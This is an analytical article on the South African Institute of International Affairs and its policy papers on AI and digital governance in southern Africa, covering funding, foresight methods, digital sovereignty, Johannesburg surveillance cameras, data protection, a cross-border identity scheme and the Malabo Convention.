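# The South African Institute of International Affairs and African perspectives on AI governance

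## The institute and how it came to work on AI

The South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA) is an independent think tank in Johannesburg that studies foreign policy and Africa's place in the world. Its researchers write on trade, climate, mining, security and relations with outside powers such as China and Russia. Since 2019 they have also written about artificial intelligence, usually as one part of digital governance, alongside internet access, data protection and digital identity. They address most of their advice on these subjects to the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc of 16 states.

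The African Union (AU) is an organisation of 55 African states. The G20, a forum of major economies, admitted the AU as a member in its own right in 2023. The G20 takes advice from the Think20 (T20), its official group of think tanks.

A bipartisan group of politicians, academics and newspaper editors set up the institute in Cape Town in 1934, according to SAIIA's own history. Chatham House (2020), the British foreign-policy institute in London, traces the founding to proposals it made a year earlier at a conference on Commonwealth relations.

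Accounts differ on when SAIIA moved to the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Some give 1944, but the institute's home on the campus, Jan Smuts House, is a memorial to a prime minister who died in 1950, so the institute cannot have arrived there in 1944. SAIIA's history dates only the start of the move north, which it places between 1944 and 1954. SAIIA (2013) gives 1960, which fits the library's history, SAIIA's *Anniversary*, where the merger of the institute's two libraries into the Jan Smuts House Library is dated to between 1959 and 1961.

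Under apartheid the institute wrote mainly about South Africa's foreign policy. Its peer-reviewed quarterly, the *South African Journal of International Affairs*, first appeared in 1993. The institute's agenda widened to the rest of the continent after 1994, as chief executive Elizabeth Sidiropoulos recalled in SAIIA's *Marking a Milestone* (2024). She still leads the institute, and Moeletsi Mbeki chairs it.

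SAIIA's website now lists five research programmes: African Governance and Diplomacy, Climate and Natural Resources, Economic Resilience and Inclusion, Foreign Policy, and SAIIA Futures. Some descriptions still list only the first four. Deon Cloete leads SAIIA Futures, which practises foresight, the structured study of how a policy field might develop. Its staff have written most of the digital papers.

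### Funding and independence

SAIIA is funded by grants, commissions and memberships. Its donor page, *Core Funders*, lists two core funders, the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (a German political foundation close to the Christian Democrats) and Sweden's aid agency, Sida. It also lists many donors to single projects, including the European Union, Norway's foreign ministry and the United States Agency for International Development (USAID). The page is undated and clearly old, since it still includes a British ministry that closed in 2020.

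Amounts are harder to find, but the Swedish government's aid database, in Openaid's *SAIIA, South Africa Institute of International Affairs, Core support 2013-2017*, puts Sida's core support at 14 million kronor from May 2013 to June 2016, or about 4.4 million a year. The German funding is more current. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation has supported an internship scheme at the institute since 1999 and helped welcome a new group of interns in February (SAIIA, 2026). It also supported both digital papers that SAIIA Futures published in 2025.

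The United States closed USAID in July 2025, which probably had little effect on SAIIA's AI work. SAIIA's donor page links the agency to one project, on the governance of mining and other extractive industries, and the 2025 digital papers acknowledge only German support. The effect on the rest of SAIIA's budget is unclear, because the institute's own publication on the closure, *Reporting Unsupported* (2026), is about the damage to African media.

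SAIIA's relationship with South Africa's foreign ministry, the Department of International Relations and Cooperation, is more delicate. Some accounts count the ministry among SAIIA's donors. SAIIA's own list does not, although it includes a commission from another national department for help with the international relations chapter of a 25-year review. The ministry has a clearer tie to SAIIA through the T20, as in November 2024 it chose SAIIA as one of three think tanks to run the forum during South Africa's G20 presidency. Such an appointment can influence an institute more than a grant, because it brings standing and access to officials, and an institute that hopes for another has a reason to soften its criticism of the ministry. The contact has continued, and SAIIA's *Post SONA Dialogue Concept Note* (2026) listed the ministry's director-general as a keynote speaker, subject to confirmation,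 for the launch of a digital paper in February 2026.

SAIIA answers such doubts with statements of principle and with disclosure. Its national chairman said in 2015 that the institute had a duty to "raise politically difficult issues" (SAIIA 2015). Its policy papers carry a notice that the views are the authors' own. It has published annual reviews with sections on finances and funders, such as *Annual Review 2021-22* (2023). SARECO's undated profile, *SAIIA*, claims that the institute has a five-star rating from Transparify, which grades think tanks on how openly they name their donors.

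These safeguards offer modest protection. Disclosure lets readers look for influence but does not prevent it, and it works only while the donor list is up to date. The spread of partners probably helps more. Events on SAIIA's *G20 Conference in West Africa* page include one with the Chinese embassy, one with Russia's Valdai Discussion Club and one with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, and none of them could easily dictate a line that suited all three. The publication record is also some evidence of independence. SAIIA has published *The City Surveillance State*, a study of Johannesburg's surveillance cameras, and in July 2025 a paper on repression in Mozambique, a SADC member, though neither tests its willingness to criticise the foreign ministry.

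### The output on AI

SAIIA tags four publications, two events and one news item on its website as "Artificial Intelligence". They fall under three of the five programmes, and no programme focuses on AI. The tag misses some relevant work, including the 2025 paper on digital infrastructure, but only one of the twelve papers that SAIIA published in its Policy Insights series between July 2025 and May 2026 was about digital policy.

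SAIIA's line of work on AI began in October 2019 with *Harnessing the 4IR in SADC* (Markowitz, 2019). "4IR" stands for the fourth industrial revolution, a label the World Economic Forum popularised for the combined effect of automation and digital connection. Chelsea Markowitz listed AI as one of several technologies, beside 3D printing and blockchain. She was worried about development, because poor countries had traditionally industrialised through cheap factory labour and automation was making that labour less of an advantage. Only 24% of people in Africa used the internet in 2018, against 80% in Europe. She concluded that southern African governments should put affordable connections and digital skills first, and she left policies for AI itself outside the paper's scope. SAIIA's later work has largely kept that order of priorities.

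SAIIA then took the theme to the SADC Secretariat, the bloc's administrative arm, and the two planned a joint webinar. In *SADC's readiness to take up 4IR opportunities*, SAIIA gives the webinar's date as Wednesday 31 March 2020, but 31 March fell on a Wednesday in 2021, so the year may be wrong. In February 2022, Gatune and Cloete's *SADC Industrialisation Futures* presented the same technologies as a chance for the region's industries to skip older stages of growth. A paper on digital geopolitics, the competition between states for power through technology and data, followed that year, and one on digital rights followed in August 2024.

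SAIIA's work on AI increased in 2025, when South Africa held the G20 presidency. It published a paper on skills in March and one on digital public infrastructure in November, and it reported on AI and trade from the World Trade Organization's Public Forum. In May 2026 it held a webinar on AI and jobs with the Gates Foundation. According to SAIIA's *AI, Employment and Economic Inclusion in Africa* (2026), the session covered job losses, bias in recruitment systems, "digital colonialism" and South Africa's draft national AI policy. The panelists were a South African official, a UN telecommunications specialist and a researcher from the Global Center on AI Governance. In August 2026 SAIIA's journal published a special issue on digital technology and peace. SAIIA's *SAJIA Special Issue Vol. 33.2* (2026) describes articles on tech diplomacy, cyber-enabled terrorism and the limits of fact-checking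 during elections.

*Skills Foresight in SADC* (Mwagiru, Cloete and Mzinyati, March 2025) comes closest to a study of AI's effect on work. It found that enrolment in education had risen across the region without a matching rise in graduation. Formal curricula change slowly because approval takes a long time, while newer kinds of training adapt faster but lack quality control. The paper also found a shortage of African data and languages in AI systems, and weak regulation of the technology. It called on SADC to adopt a region-wide system for anticipating skills needs and to set up accreditation for digital and green skills, both by 2026.

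This diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper draws on two conferences, in 2021 and 2023, and on a 2023 workshop about AI and the future of work in Africa. It does not estimate how many workers lack which skills or how many jobs AI might change, and it acknowledges that the region's skills system "remains insufficiently assessed".

SAIIA also has a stake in the advice. One of the four recommendations is that SAIIA Futures and a university centre should build a regional framework for planning skills ahead of need. The other three are addressed to the SADC Secretariat, which has also commissioned research from SAIIA. This overlap between adviser, client and proposed contractor does not make the recommendations wrong, but for the AI work it is a more immediate concern than anything the foreign ministry has done.

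### The Futures Triangle and its limits

The digital papers use a shared set of methods in varying proportions. Markowitz reviewed policy documents and interviewed policy and industry experts. The later papers from SAIIA Futures keep the document review and add workshops, in which invited participants consider where a policy field is heading. Mzinyati and Cloete (2025) give the clearest example in *Digital Public Infrastructure Futures*, which covers the shared systems for digital identity, payments and data exchange that public and private services run on. They mapped the region's institutions and policies, used published data and conference discussions, and held a foresight session in Addis Ababa.

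The session used the Futures Triangle, a method developed by the futurist Sohail Inayatullah. Participants sort what they know into three groups: the futures they want (the pull), the trends already under way (the push) and the constraints from the past (the weight). They then compare the groups to see which of the futures they want look achievable. A selection of the entries that Mzinyati and Cloete report shows how this works.

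| Force | Entries for digital infrastructure in SADC |
|---|---|
| Pull of the future | Access to services for all citizens; national control over data; systems that work across borders; a mix of state control and market competition |
| Push of the present | South Africa's G20 presidency in 2025; the AU's membership of the G20; recognition that the region needs to cooperate and invest in local data |
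| Weight of the past | Inadequate infrastructure; conflicting regulation; reliance on foreign technology providers; shortage of money and technical resources |

National control over data, for example, is a goal in the first row, but the third row lists two obstacles to it, reliance on foreign providers and lack of money. The second row offers little that would help with either. Its most definite entries are diplomatic openings, such as a seat at the G20, which does not pay for a data centre or replace a supplier. Anyone who reads the three rows together can see that the goal lacks a force behind it, and can ask where one might come from. The method is good at exposing such gaps because it makes a group state its hopes next to its obstacles.

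The framework does not show how strong each force is. Its rows carry no weights or probabilities, so a well-documented obstacle counts the same as a passing impression. Mzinyati and Cloete conclude that the main threat to the region's plans is fragmented policy and slow regulation, not a lack of technology, but the third row lists inadequate infrastructure alongside fragmented regulation without ranking them. The conclusion may well be right, but it has to rest on the document review. The claim that the framework "ensured the recommendations are both ambitious and practical" also goes too far, because whether a proposal is practical depends on cost, law and political support, which the session did not measure.

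Entries can also go out of date quickly. South Africa's G20 presidency, one of the main drivers, ended on 30 November 2025, and SAIIA's own list dates the paper to 1 December.

The result also depends on who took part, and Mzinyati and Cloete do not report how many people attended, whom they represented or where they disagreed. Addis Ababa is the seat of the AU, but Ethiopia is not a SADC member, and officials and experts who gather there may see the region differently from, for example, a telecoms regulator in Malawi. It is also difficult to separate the participants' views from those of Mzinyati and Cloete, who compiled the table themselves. The table's fuller version recommends learning from India and Brazil, the two countries they had already chosen as case studies.

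The institute has documented this kind of work more fully for a project on training for South Africa's green hydrogen industry. SAIIA's *Working with the Future* reports that the project had more than 60 participants from government, business, universities, labour and civil society, and that it included a three-day in-person workshop, two online policy dialogues and a series of interviews.

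## Digital sovereignty and competition between the great powers

SAIIA made its fullest argument about technology and foreign power in *SADC Futures of Digital Geopolitics*, published in October 2022. Hofmeyr, Wolf and Cloete (2022) urged southern Africa to seek digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or region to govern the data, infrastructure and technology it depends on. They feared the alternative was "digital colonialism", in which foreign companies and governments shape the region's digital life for their own benefit.

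Outside powers build most of Africa's networks, and Hofmeyr and colleagues credited one Chinese company, Huawei, with 50% of the continent's 3G networks and 70% of its 4G. They argued that a government that buys a foreign system also takes on some of its maker's norms and assumptions, and that technical standards make the choice hard to reverse. Market leaders write most of these standards, which determine which equipment works together, so changing suppliers is costly. The paper concluded that southern Africa needed common rules on data, a say in international standards and, in the longer run, technology companies of its own. Such companies were a distant prospect, since investment in African start-ups had reached $1.2 billion, less than 1% of the US figure.

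The dispute between the US and China made digital sovereignty an urgent issue. In 2019 the US imposed sanctions on Huawei and pressed its allies to keep the company out of their 5G networks. If the world's technology split into Western and Chinese systems that worked badly together, African states might have to choose between them. Few had done so by 2022, when a US-led declaration on the future of the internet drew 61 signatories. Hofmeyr and colleagues counted only two from Africa, Niger and Cabo Verde, neither of which belongs to SADC.

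### Three models and four outcomes

The paper compares how the US, China and Europe govern technology, and a separate table describes SADC under the same headings.

| | Approach | Role of the state | Data privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | An open digital domain, with data flowing freely across borders | Hands-off regulator that steps in after the fact | Law protects people from government more than from companies |
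| China | State-centred sovereignty, with state security ahead of individual liberty | Steers innovation towards the state's priorities | Law protects people from companies but not from the state |
| Europe | Human-centred sovereignty, with a duty to protect citizens' liberties | Creates the conditions for an industry with democratic values | Law protects people from both |
| SADC | Regional sovereignty, with technology serving inclusive growth | Hands-off regulator that steps in after the fact | Law protects people from government more than from companies |

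SADC's goal resembles Europe's, but its other two entries repeat the American ones word for word. Hofmeyr and colleagues do not comment on the match. It implies that the region aspires to sovereignty while its governments practise something close to the US model. That is a weak position, because the companies a hands-off government in southern Africa leaves alone are mostly foreign, whereas those the US government leaves alone are based in the US and subject to its courts.

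One row cannot describe the privacy law of 16 legal systems, and the privacy entry also conflicts with the rest of the paper. The entry presents a law that protects people from government first, but elsewhere the paper describes much of the region's privacy law as vague constitutional clauses, with loopholes that can favour the state.

A diagram then sets out four outcomes: digital sovereignty, digital autocracy, digital monopoly and digital colonialism. The first three correspond roughly to the European, Chinese and American models, and digital colonialism is the risk for a region without a model of its own. SADC appears twice, each time with a question mark. One axis runs from human-centred, regulated governance to state-centred, deregulated governance. This is confusing because China is state-centred and regulates heavily. The paper itself describes how the Chinese state reined in the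 technology companies Alibaba and Tencent.

Hofmeyr and colleagues also misdescribe China's "social credit" system as one that uses AI to score ordinary citizens and grants or withholds privileges accordingly. China has no such national score. The system consists mostly of blacklists, such as the courts' list of people who fail to pay judgments against them, and records of whether companies obey regulations. Some cities tried points schemes for residents, with limited effect. The paper's broader point, that the Chinese state can demand data from companies, still holds.

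### Who builds the networks, and what comes with them

The 70% figure for Huawei dates from at least March 2019, when 256 Business News' *Chinese telecom solutions suit African pockets* credited it, by way of an article in *Foreign Policy*, to Cobus van Staden, a researcher at SAIIA. *China's Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa* (Akwagyiram, 2026) still used it seven years later. Because construction continued during those years, the figure is best treated as historical rather than current.

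More recent evidence is only a ranking, in which the research firm Omdia placed Huawei first in the market for radio network equipment in the Middle East and Africa, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Omdia on resurgence of Huawei* (2025). The ranking does not establish Huawei's position in SADC. But another firm, Dell'Oro, classed the market as highly concentrated in five of the six regions it tracks, so operators in most regions have few suppliers to choose from.

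It is much less certain that Chinese equipment brings Chinese ideas about government. The 2022 paper concedes limited evidence that China is trying to impose its model abroad. *Chinese model of internet sovereignty in Africa*, an article in the *African Human Rights Law Journal*, makes the stronger claim that China spreads its technology to promote a government-supervised internet.

*China's Digital Silk Road in Africa and the Future of Internet Governance*, a study on SAIIA's website, compared Chinese loans for African technology projects between 2000 and 2018 with statements at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN body for telecoms standards. It found very little relationship between borrowing from China and publicly supporting Huawei at the ITU. However, public statements are a crude measure of influence, and African states made few interventions there.

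Dependence does not require a shared ideology. Akwagyiram points out that African governments will now rely on a handful of firms for maintenance, upgrades and training. This lock-in is more direct than the kind the 2022 paper stresses, which works through standards bodies. The paper cites Houlin Zhao, the Chinese head of the ITU at the time, as one sign of Beijing's influence. Zhao left at the end of 2022 and an American took over, but there is no reason to think this changed who services Africa's networks.

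### Bargaining power

Until the region has an industry of its own, Hofmeyr and colleagues want it to use its power as a customer. Africa's population is young and growing quickly, so technology companies will want access to it, and governments could use their infrastructure contracts to gain influence over standards. Earlier in the paper, though, they write that the EU's large market gives it influence over technology policy, "unlike countries in the Global South". The two statements are consistent only if the African market grows a great deal or African states learn to buy jointly.

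The market is still small. *The Mobile Economy Africa 2026* (2026), by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, shows that only 28% of the population used mobile internet in 2024. Another 63% had coverage but did not use it. These are the potential customers the paper refers to, but companies respond more to revenue than to the number of people they could reach. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) observed that online platforms moderate content mainly for rich markets, which can force them to act. In 2020, 87% of the time spent training algorithms to detect disinformation went on English content, although only 9% of users spoke English.

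Buying separately weakens each state further. If Malawi alone refuses a supplier's terms, the supplier loses one small contract and can offer a neighbouring country a better deal, but it would lose the whole region if all 16 SADC members refused together. A loan can remove even the threat of refusal if signing it commits the government to a supplier. Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) cites research that found loans for surveillance systems were conditional on buying Chinese technology.

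South Africa shows how hard it is for even a large economy to act alone. Its 2021 draft data policy declared that data generated in the country was South African property. The final version, in 2024, praised the free flow of data and its value to multinationals. Gagliardone (2026), in *Flows Before Borders*, accepts that corporate lobbying may explain part of the change but still considers the draft misguided, because data is worth little to a state that lacks the means to use it. On this view, African states would gain more by pooling particular kinds of data, such as health or farming data, across borders. This argument weakens the 2022 paper's comparison of data with oil, since a state can sell oil without being able to refine it.

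The bargaining argument would be stronger with a plan for joint purchasing. Hofmeyr and colleagues recommend common frameworks and transparent procurement, but not a joint buyer. They suggest the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of overseas technology projects, as a possible route to 5G, without discussing how this would affect the dependence they warn about. Rival offers would also strengthen a buyer's position. They have hopes for Europe, but add the caution "if materialised". Europe pledged €150 billion of investment in Africa in 2021, only part of it for digital projects.

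### Sovereignty as a pretext

The paper's main concern is how African governments themselves might use digital sovereignty. The idea appeals to democrats and autocrats alike. China takes it to mean a state's freedom from foreign interference, while the EU, in the paper's account, emphasises the rights of individuals. A government that controls data and networks can watch its critics, tax social media or shut down the internet, and present this as resistance to foreign platforms. Shutdowns coincided with several African conflicts and helped hide human rights abuses from the public. Hofmeyr and colleagues also warn that control over data may simply transfer the profits from international to local elites.

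Their safeguard is national law that protects rights, with the AU's 2022 guidance for member states, the Data Policy Framework, as a common reference. This leaves a gap, because the governments most likely to abuse the powers would also write the laws.

They cite a SAIIA briefing, *The City Surveillance State* (Kwet, 2021), as evidence of the danger. It examines Johannesburg's Safe City project, which feeds street cameras into a central control room. The network began around 2003, when a business group installed 16 cameras to protect banks. The city took the project over around 2008, and by the time of the briefing the control room had 512 cameras. Software provided basic video analysis, and facial recognition was in a pilot phase.

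Huawei supplied the facial recognition equipment, and another Chinese company, Hikvision, supplied the basic cameras. Kwet also lists Canadian, German and US suppliers, and the city was testing a platform from a South African state research council. It is difficult to see any one country's norms in this mix, or to blame an authoritarian supplier for what a democratic city chose to assemble.

The strongest evidence comes from the city's own officials, who told Kwet that they envisaged using facial recognition to police undocumented people and video analysis to police protests over public services. They also admitted that they had no studies showing that the cameras reduced crime. The proposed policing uses were still plans, and the briefing documents no case of the city using the system against protesters.

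Kwet recommended abolishing the control centres and banning video analysis in public places, with rare exceptions. This goes further than the evidence supports, because there are too few studies to show whether the cameras work. According to industry figures reported by ProtectionWeb, one inner-city network led to 60 arrests in 2024, but that does not show that crime fell.

Huawei did not reply to Kwet, the research council refused to discuss policing, and the chief executive of Vumacam, a private company with its own camera network, would not speak on the record. Neither the city nor the vendors seem to have responded publicly to the briefing.

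The closest thing to a reply comes from an earlier dispute between Vumacam and the city's roads agency. The agency had stopped considering permits for Vumacam's cameras, reportedly because it was concerned that the company was spying on innocent people. In August 2020 the high court found the suspension unlawful (McLeod, 2020, *Vumacam wins 'spy camera' court case against city*). Vumacam's chief executive told TechCentral that the company's privacy measures exceeded international standards and complained of a "campaign of misinformation".

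The briefing also reported that the city was considering linking private cameras to its control room. The City of Johannesburg's *City inks MoU with VumaCam to combat crime* announced a two-year deal with Vumacam to do so, apparently in March 2023. The provincial government gained access to 6,000 of the company's cameras in February 2024, according to TechCentral's *Vumacam partners with Gauteng in anti-crime drive* (2024).

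Regulation has not kept up. In February 2025 Johannesburg's city council passed a by-law that required owners to register private cameras with a view of public spaces. It also gave police access to the footage (Ndlovu, 2025, *Joburg under fire over CCTV by-law*). The council repealed it that September after a court challenge and complaints from camera operators and property owners. The objections described in *Joburg council scraps CCTV by-law after public outcry* (Moyo, 2025) were mostly about fees, red tape and the burden on camera owners, with little attention to the people being filmed.

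The Johannesburg case supports only part of the claim Hofmeyr and colleagues use it to make. Surveillance spread there under weak oversight, but the city justified its cameras as a response to crime, and Kwet's briefing does not discuss sovereignty.

Evidence from other countries shows a similar pattern. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) summarises research by Britain's Institute of Development Studies, which found that 11 African governments have spent more than $2 billion on facial recognition and car-tracking systems. Governments frequently used systems marketed for public safety against opponents and activists, the researchers found, according to the South China Morning Post. Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, but the researchers set out to map Chinese systems, so the result does not show China's share of the market. If safety is governments'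 usual pretext for surveillance, guarding against misuse of the word "sovereignty" would miss much of the problem.

### The competition over AI

Since 2022 the rivalry has extended from networks to AI. The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026) describes several American offers early in the year. The AI company Anthropic signed a three-year agreement with Rwanda covering education, health and public administration. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation began a $50 million health partnership, and the US government announced a Tech Corps of volunteers to promote US technology abroad.

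China's main advantage is in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. By late 2025 Chinese models made up more than 45% of downloads among leading open models, according to the Atlantic Council. Microsoft, which competes with the Chinese model DeepSeek, estimates that Africans use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions.

These offers create different kinds of dependence. Tech Policy Press set out the options for South Africa. DeepSeek on Huawei's servers is cheap, but the data might be subject to Chinese law. Closed US models are more capable, but their users depend entirely on the developers for access. An open-weight model on local servers would keep the data under South African rules, if the country has the servers.

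SAIIA's mid-2026 op-ed *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* calls sovereignty that depends on foreign hardware "rented". Africa has about 1% of the world's data centre capacity, while the US and China together have roughly 86%. No foreign government can switch off a model that someone has already downloaded, but the model still runs on foreign chips. Even the AI data centre of Cassava Technologies, an African company, uses hardware from the US chipmaker Nvidia, which is also a Cassava shareholder.

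Such figures are approximate. Manouan (2026) describes an interactive map of Africa's AI-ready computing systems as the first open-source effort to compile the data. Projects also face obstacles other than money, such as electricity supply. A planned $1 billion data centre in Kenya, backed by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, would have needed a third of the country's generating capacity. SAIIA's op-ed describes the project as suspended, and Akwagyiram reports that it will not go ahead.

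The op-ed reverses the priorities of the 2022 paper, which put common rules first and treated home-grown industry as a longer-term aim. It argues that only those who own the infrastructure have the power to write the rules. Europe is a counterexample, because companies often apply its rules worldwide even though it has no technology giants to match those of the US or China. A rich market can substitute for ownership, but Africa does not yet have one. European rules also increasingly influence African regulators, according to Bulelani Jili of Georgetown University, quoted in an article that *The Star* republished from the *South China Morning Post*.

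The op-ed's practical advice is more modest. It suggests sharing computing power across the region, starting from a state-owned South African centre that already serves its neighbours, and supporting small open-source models. It also proposes that the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, negotiate together for chips. BRICS would then be the collective buyer missing from the 2022 paper, but it is an awkward choice. South Africa is the only SADC state in the group, so a deal would not automatically cover the other 15, and China would be both a buyer and one of the main sellers.

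## Data governance, digital rights and cyber security law

Even a state that owns its servers and chips must decide what officials and companies may do with the personal data on them. In *Futures of Digital Rights in SADC*, Musoni, Mzinyati and Cloete (2024) argued that southern African governments neglect this question because they treat digital policy mainly as economic policy. SADC's development plan for 2020 to 2030 prioritises digital infrastructure but pays little attention to digital rights, such as privacy and free expression online. Melody Musoni had previously advised the SADC Secretariat on data protection.

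### Putting rights first

Governments in the region are building databases of fingerprints, photographs and other biometric data for identity cards, passports and population registers. Tanzania and Mozambique also require fingerprints to register a SIM card, which makes it hard to use a phone anonymously. Musoni and colleagues add that facial recognition is spreading through airports, border posts and public spaces, but they give no figures or source. Most of their evidence of abuse concerns older methods. Zimbabwe's government ordered a three-day internet shutdown in 2019 after protests over fuel prices, and Zambians lost access to social media for 48 hours during the 2021 election. The press reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had intercepted the communications of opposition members and bloggers for the Zambian authorities.

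By October 2023, 12 of SADC's 16 members had data protection laws, Malawi and Namibia had drafts, and Comoros and Mozambique had no law. Only seven had a working regulator. South Africa has one, but even there practice lags behind the law. After the Constitutional Court found the country's interception law invalid because it lacked safeguards, the judge who oversees interceptions still complained of unlawful ones. Musoni and colleagues praise the regulator for suing the police over the sharing of rape victims' details, but the statement they cite announced only an assessment of possible violations.

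They expect AI to add to these problems. AI systems collect large amounts of data in ways that existing laws only partly cover, and biased data can lead them to discriminate against Africans. Fraudsters had already used AI to impersonate the chair of the AU Commission, fooling several European diplomats. SADC had no AI policy of its own at the time. Musoni and colleagues also report the objection that early regulation would stifle innovation, and mention regulatory "sandboxes", where companies try out new systems under supervision, as a compromise.

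Musoni and colleagues' proposals go beyond privacy to "data justice", a term they take from the AU's Data Policy Framework. It means fairness in how people are made visible, represented and treated as a result of the data they produce. Privacy law mainly protects people from having too much recorded about them, while data justice also covers people about whom too little is recorded, such as a migrant whom no bank can identify. Their stated goal of data free from any historical or structural inequality is too strict, because no dataset drawn from an unequal society could meet it. It would be more practical to ask whether gaps in the data cause a system to treat people unfairly, and who has to correct this.

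The paper calls for a SADC strategy on digital rights and asks that the bloc's next development plan, for 2030 to 2040, focus on human rights. It wants states to make internet access a legal right, require a judge's approval before officials intercept communications, and assess how each digital project affects human rights. The proposals are sensible, but they share the weakness of the 2022 paper's safeguards, because the governments at fault would have to write the laws. SADC has had a model data protection law since 2013, and ten years later a quarter of its members still had no law of their own. Musoni and colleagues propose no penalty for states that ignore whatever SADC adopts next.

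### A shared identity check for 16 states

Mzinyati and Cloete returned to data governance in their November 2025 paper on digital public infrastructure. Its main example is a plan to let banks and money-transfer companies in any SADC state check the identity of customers from the other 15. Laws against money laundering require these "know your customer" checks, and migrants often fail them because a foreign company cannot verify their documents. In *Strategic Collaboration Establishes Africa's First Cross-Border Digital Identity Framework*, Co-Develop, a non-profit fund that supports the scheme, puts the number of people affected at 3.7 million. SADC's central bank governors lead the scheme, and FinMark Trust, a non-profit that promotes access to finance, provides technical help.

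In a "federated" identity system, each country keeps its own register and answers queries from the others. For example, a worker from Lesotho who wants to send money home from South Africa gives a money-transfer company a national identity number and agrees to a check. The company's system queries Lesotho's identity register through a common interface. The register compares the details with its own record and replies, and the company then decides whether to accept the customer.

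Mzinyati and Cloete want to build a consent rule into this interface. Each request would have to include a time-stamped record of the customer's explicit consent, and the interface would automatically refuse any request without one. They call this approach "techno-legal" and take it from India, where regulators supervise the technical rules of a system as well as the companies that use it. Mauritius already has a similar domestic system. Its central bank runs a platform that requires consent before any query and keeps the records for audit, and about 50 institutions use it, according to FinMark Trust's *2026 SADC Financial Inclusion Forum Report* (2026).

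A shared system also saves a great deal of work. Linking 16 states pair by pair would take 120 arrangements (16 × 15 ÷ 2), while a common hub needs only 16 connections. Mzinyati and Cloete write that the scheme avoids "16 separate" bilateral agreements, a figure that also appears in Co-Develop's announcement. This understates the saving, since 16 is roughly what the shared system needs. However, 120 is a maximum. Few people are likely to move between, say, Comoros and Lesotho, and links to the main destinations would serve most migrants. A hub also still requires legal agreement, because all 16 states have to accept the same rules.

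The consent rule can show that someone recorded the customer's consent, but not that the customer understood the request or was free to refuse. A worker who has to send wages home will probably agree to whatever the company asks. The rule also covers only requests made through the interface, so it would not stop a security service from searching its own country's register directly, or a company from misusing an answer it had obtained properly. The queries could also reveal to a government where its citizens abroad bank, which would endanger exiled dissidents unless the designers kept that information out of the records.

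Mzinyati and Cloete want the system to carry information about compliance with money-laundering rules, but a bank cannot ask a suspect for permission to share its suspicions. So the consent rule would need an exception, and they do not discuss who should define it.

The regional system does not exist yet. In its slides, FinMark Trust lists pilots between South Africa and Lesotho and between South Africa and Zimbabwe, involving four money-transfer companies, but marks only the Zimbabwe pilot as live. Co-Develop reports that migrants from Lesotho used their national identity to send money, but does not say how many. The central banks' committee planned to finalise a regional framework in 2026 and then ask member states to adopt it. Consultations with individual countries were still under way in May 2026, and participants at FinMark's forum named differences between national laws as one of the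 biggest barriers.

For now the scheme is growing through the pairwise links it was supposed to replace, which FinMark considers cheaper and faster to set up. A check costs up to $5, which is significant for someone sending a small sum, though some checks are free. The final design is unsettled. Currency Research's *Digital Public Infrastructure for Financial Inclusion* (2025) lists a regional registry among the central banks' aims, whereas FinMark wants to keep central data storage to a minimum. A large central store would be a more attractive target for hackers and weaken the claim that each state keeps control of its citizens' data.

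Mzinyati and Cloete describe the region's payment systems, to which the identity check would connect, as "robust and operational". However, only seven of the instant payment system's 47 members were making transactions in May 2026. Its operator blamed conflicting national rules and licensing limits as well as technical difficulties. This supports Mzinyati and Cloete's view that policy is a bigger obstacle than technology, but the payment systems are less robust than they suggest.

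### The Malabo Convention

Mzinyati and Cloete consider the lack of a common law perhaps the greatest risk to the scheme. The law they have in mind is the Malabo Convention, the AU's treaty on cyber security and personal data protection. It requires states to set up data protection authorities, criminalise various cyber activities and help each other with investigations. It also covers electronic transactions (summarised in Digital Watch's *African Union adopts Malabo Convention*). One clause protects people from important decisions based solely on automated processing of their data, which is directly relevant to AI. But the treaty also lets authorities process data without consent when a public task requires it, so it is less strict than the automatic refusal that Mzinyati and Cloete propose.

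The AU adopted the treaty in June 2014. It took effect only on 8 June 2023, 30 days after Mauritania deposited the 15th ratification, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force*. By October 2025, only 16 of the AU's 55 member states had ratified it. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) attributes the low number to the treaty's structure, which combines data protection, cyber security and electronic transactions. African countries have generally passed separate laws on data protection and cyber security, and they define cybercrime in different ways. A government that objects to one part of the treaty has to reject or delay all of it.

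Procedure adds to the delay. Benin's parliament approved ratification in January 2024 (Quenum, 2024, *Benin Ratifies Malabo Convention on Cybersecurity*), but the AU's list still showed no ratification that July. States can also turn to other treaties. Seychelles, which has not signed Malabo, decided in July 2026 to join the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime (Seychelles Nation, *Assembly approves accession to Budapest Convention on Cybercrime*). Zimbabwe has not signed Malabo either, but it signed the UN cybercrime convention in October 2025 (Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database). Both treaties offer states help with criminal investigations without requiring them to create a data protection authority.

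The African Union (2024) lists five SADC states that have signed the Malabo Convention and five that are parties to it, with only Mozambique and Zambia in both groups. A signature shows support, but only ratification or accession binds a state, and a state can accede without having signed. Mzinyati and Cloete's statement that Comoros, Mozambique and Zambia are the only SADC signatories is therefore out of date, and it also uses the wrong measure. The table combines the African Union's list with the 2024 paper's count of data protection laws.

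| Status in July 2024 | SADC states | With a data protection law by October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratified or acceded | Angola, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Zambia | 3 of 5 |
| Signed only | Comoros, Lesotho, South Africa | 2 of 3 |
| Neither | Botswana, Democratic Republic of Congo, Eswatini, Madagascar, Malawi, Seychelles, Tanzania, Zimbabwe | 7 of 8 |

The three names match the region's signatories before February 2023, when South Africa signed. The mistake is surprising because the 2024 paper, which Mzinyati and Cloete co-wrote, correctly names the five states that have ratified. Their broader complaint that most SADC members have not ratified is still correct.

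The last column is more damaging to their argument, because states that had ratified the treaty were less likely to have a data protection law than states that had not even signed it. There are too few states to suggest that ratification does any harm, but some have joined the treaty without passing such a law, and others have passed one without joining.

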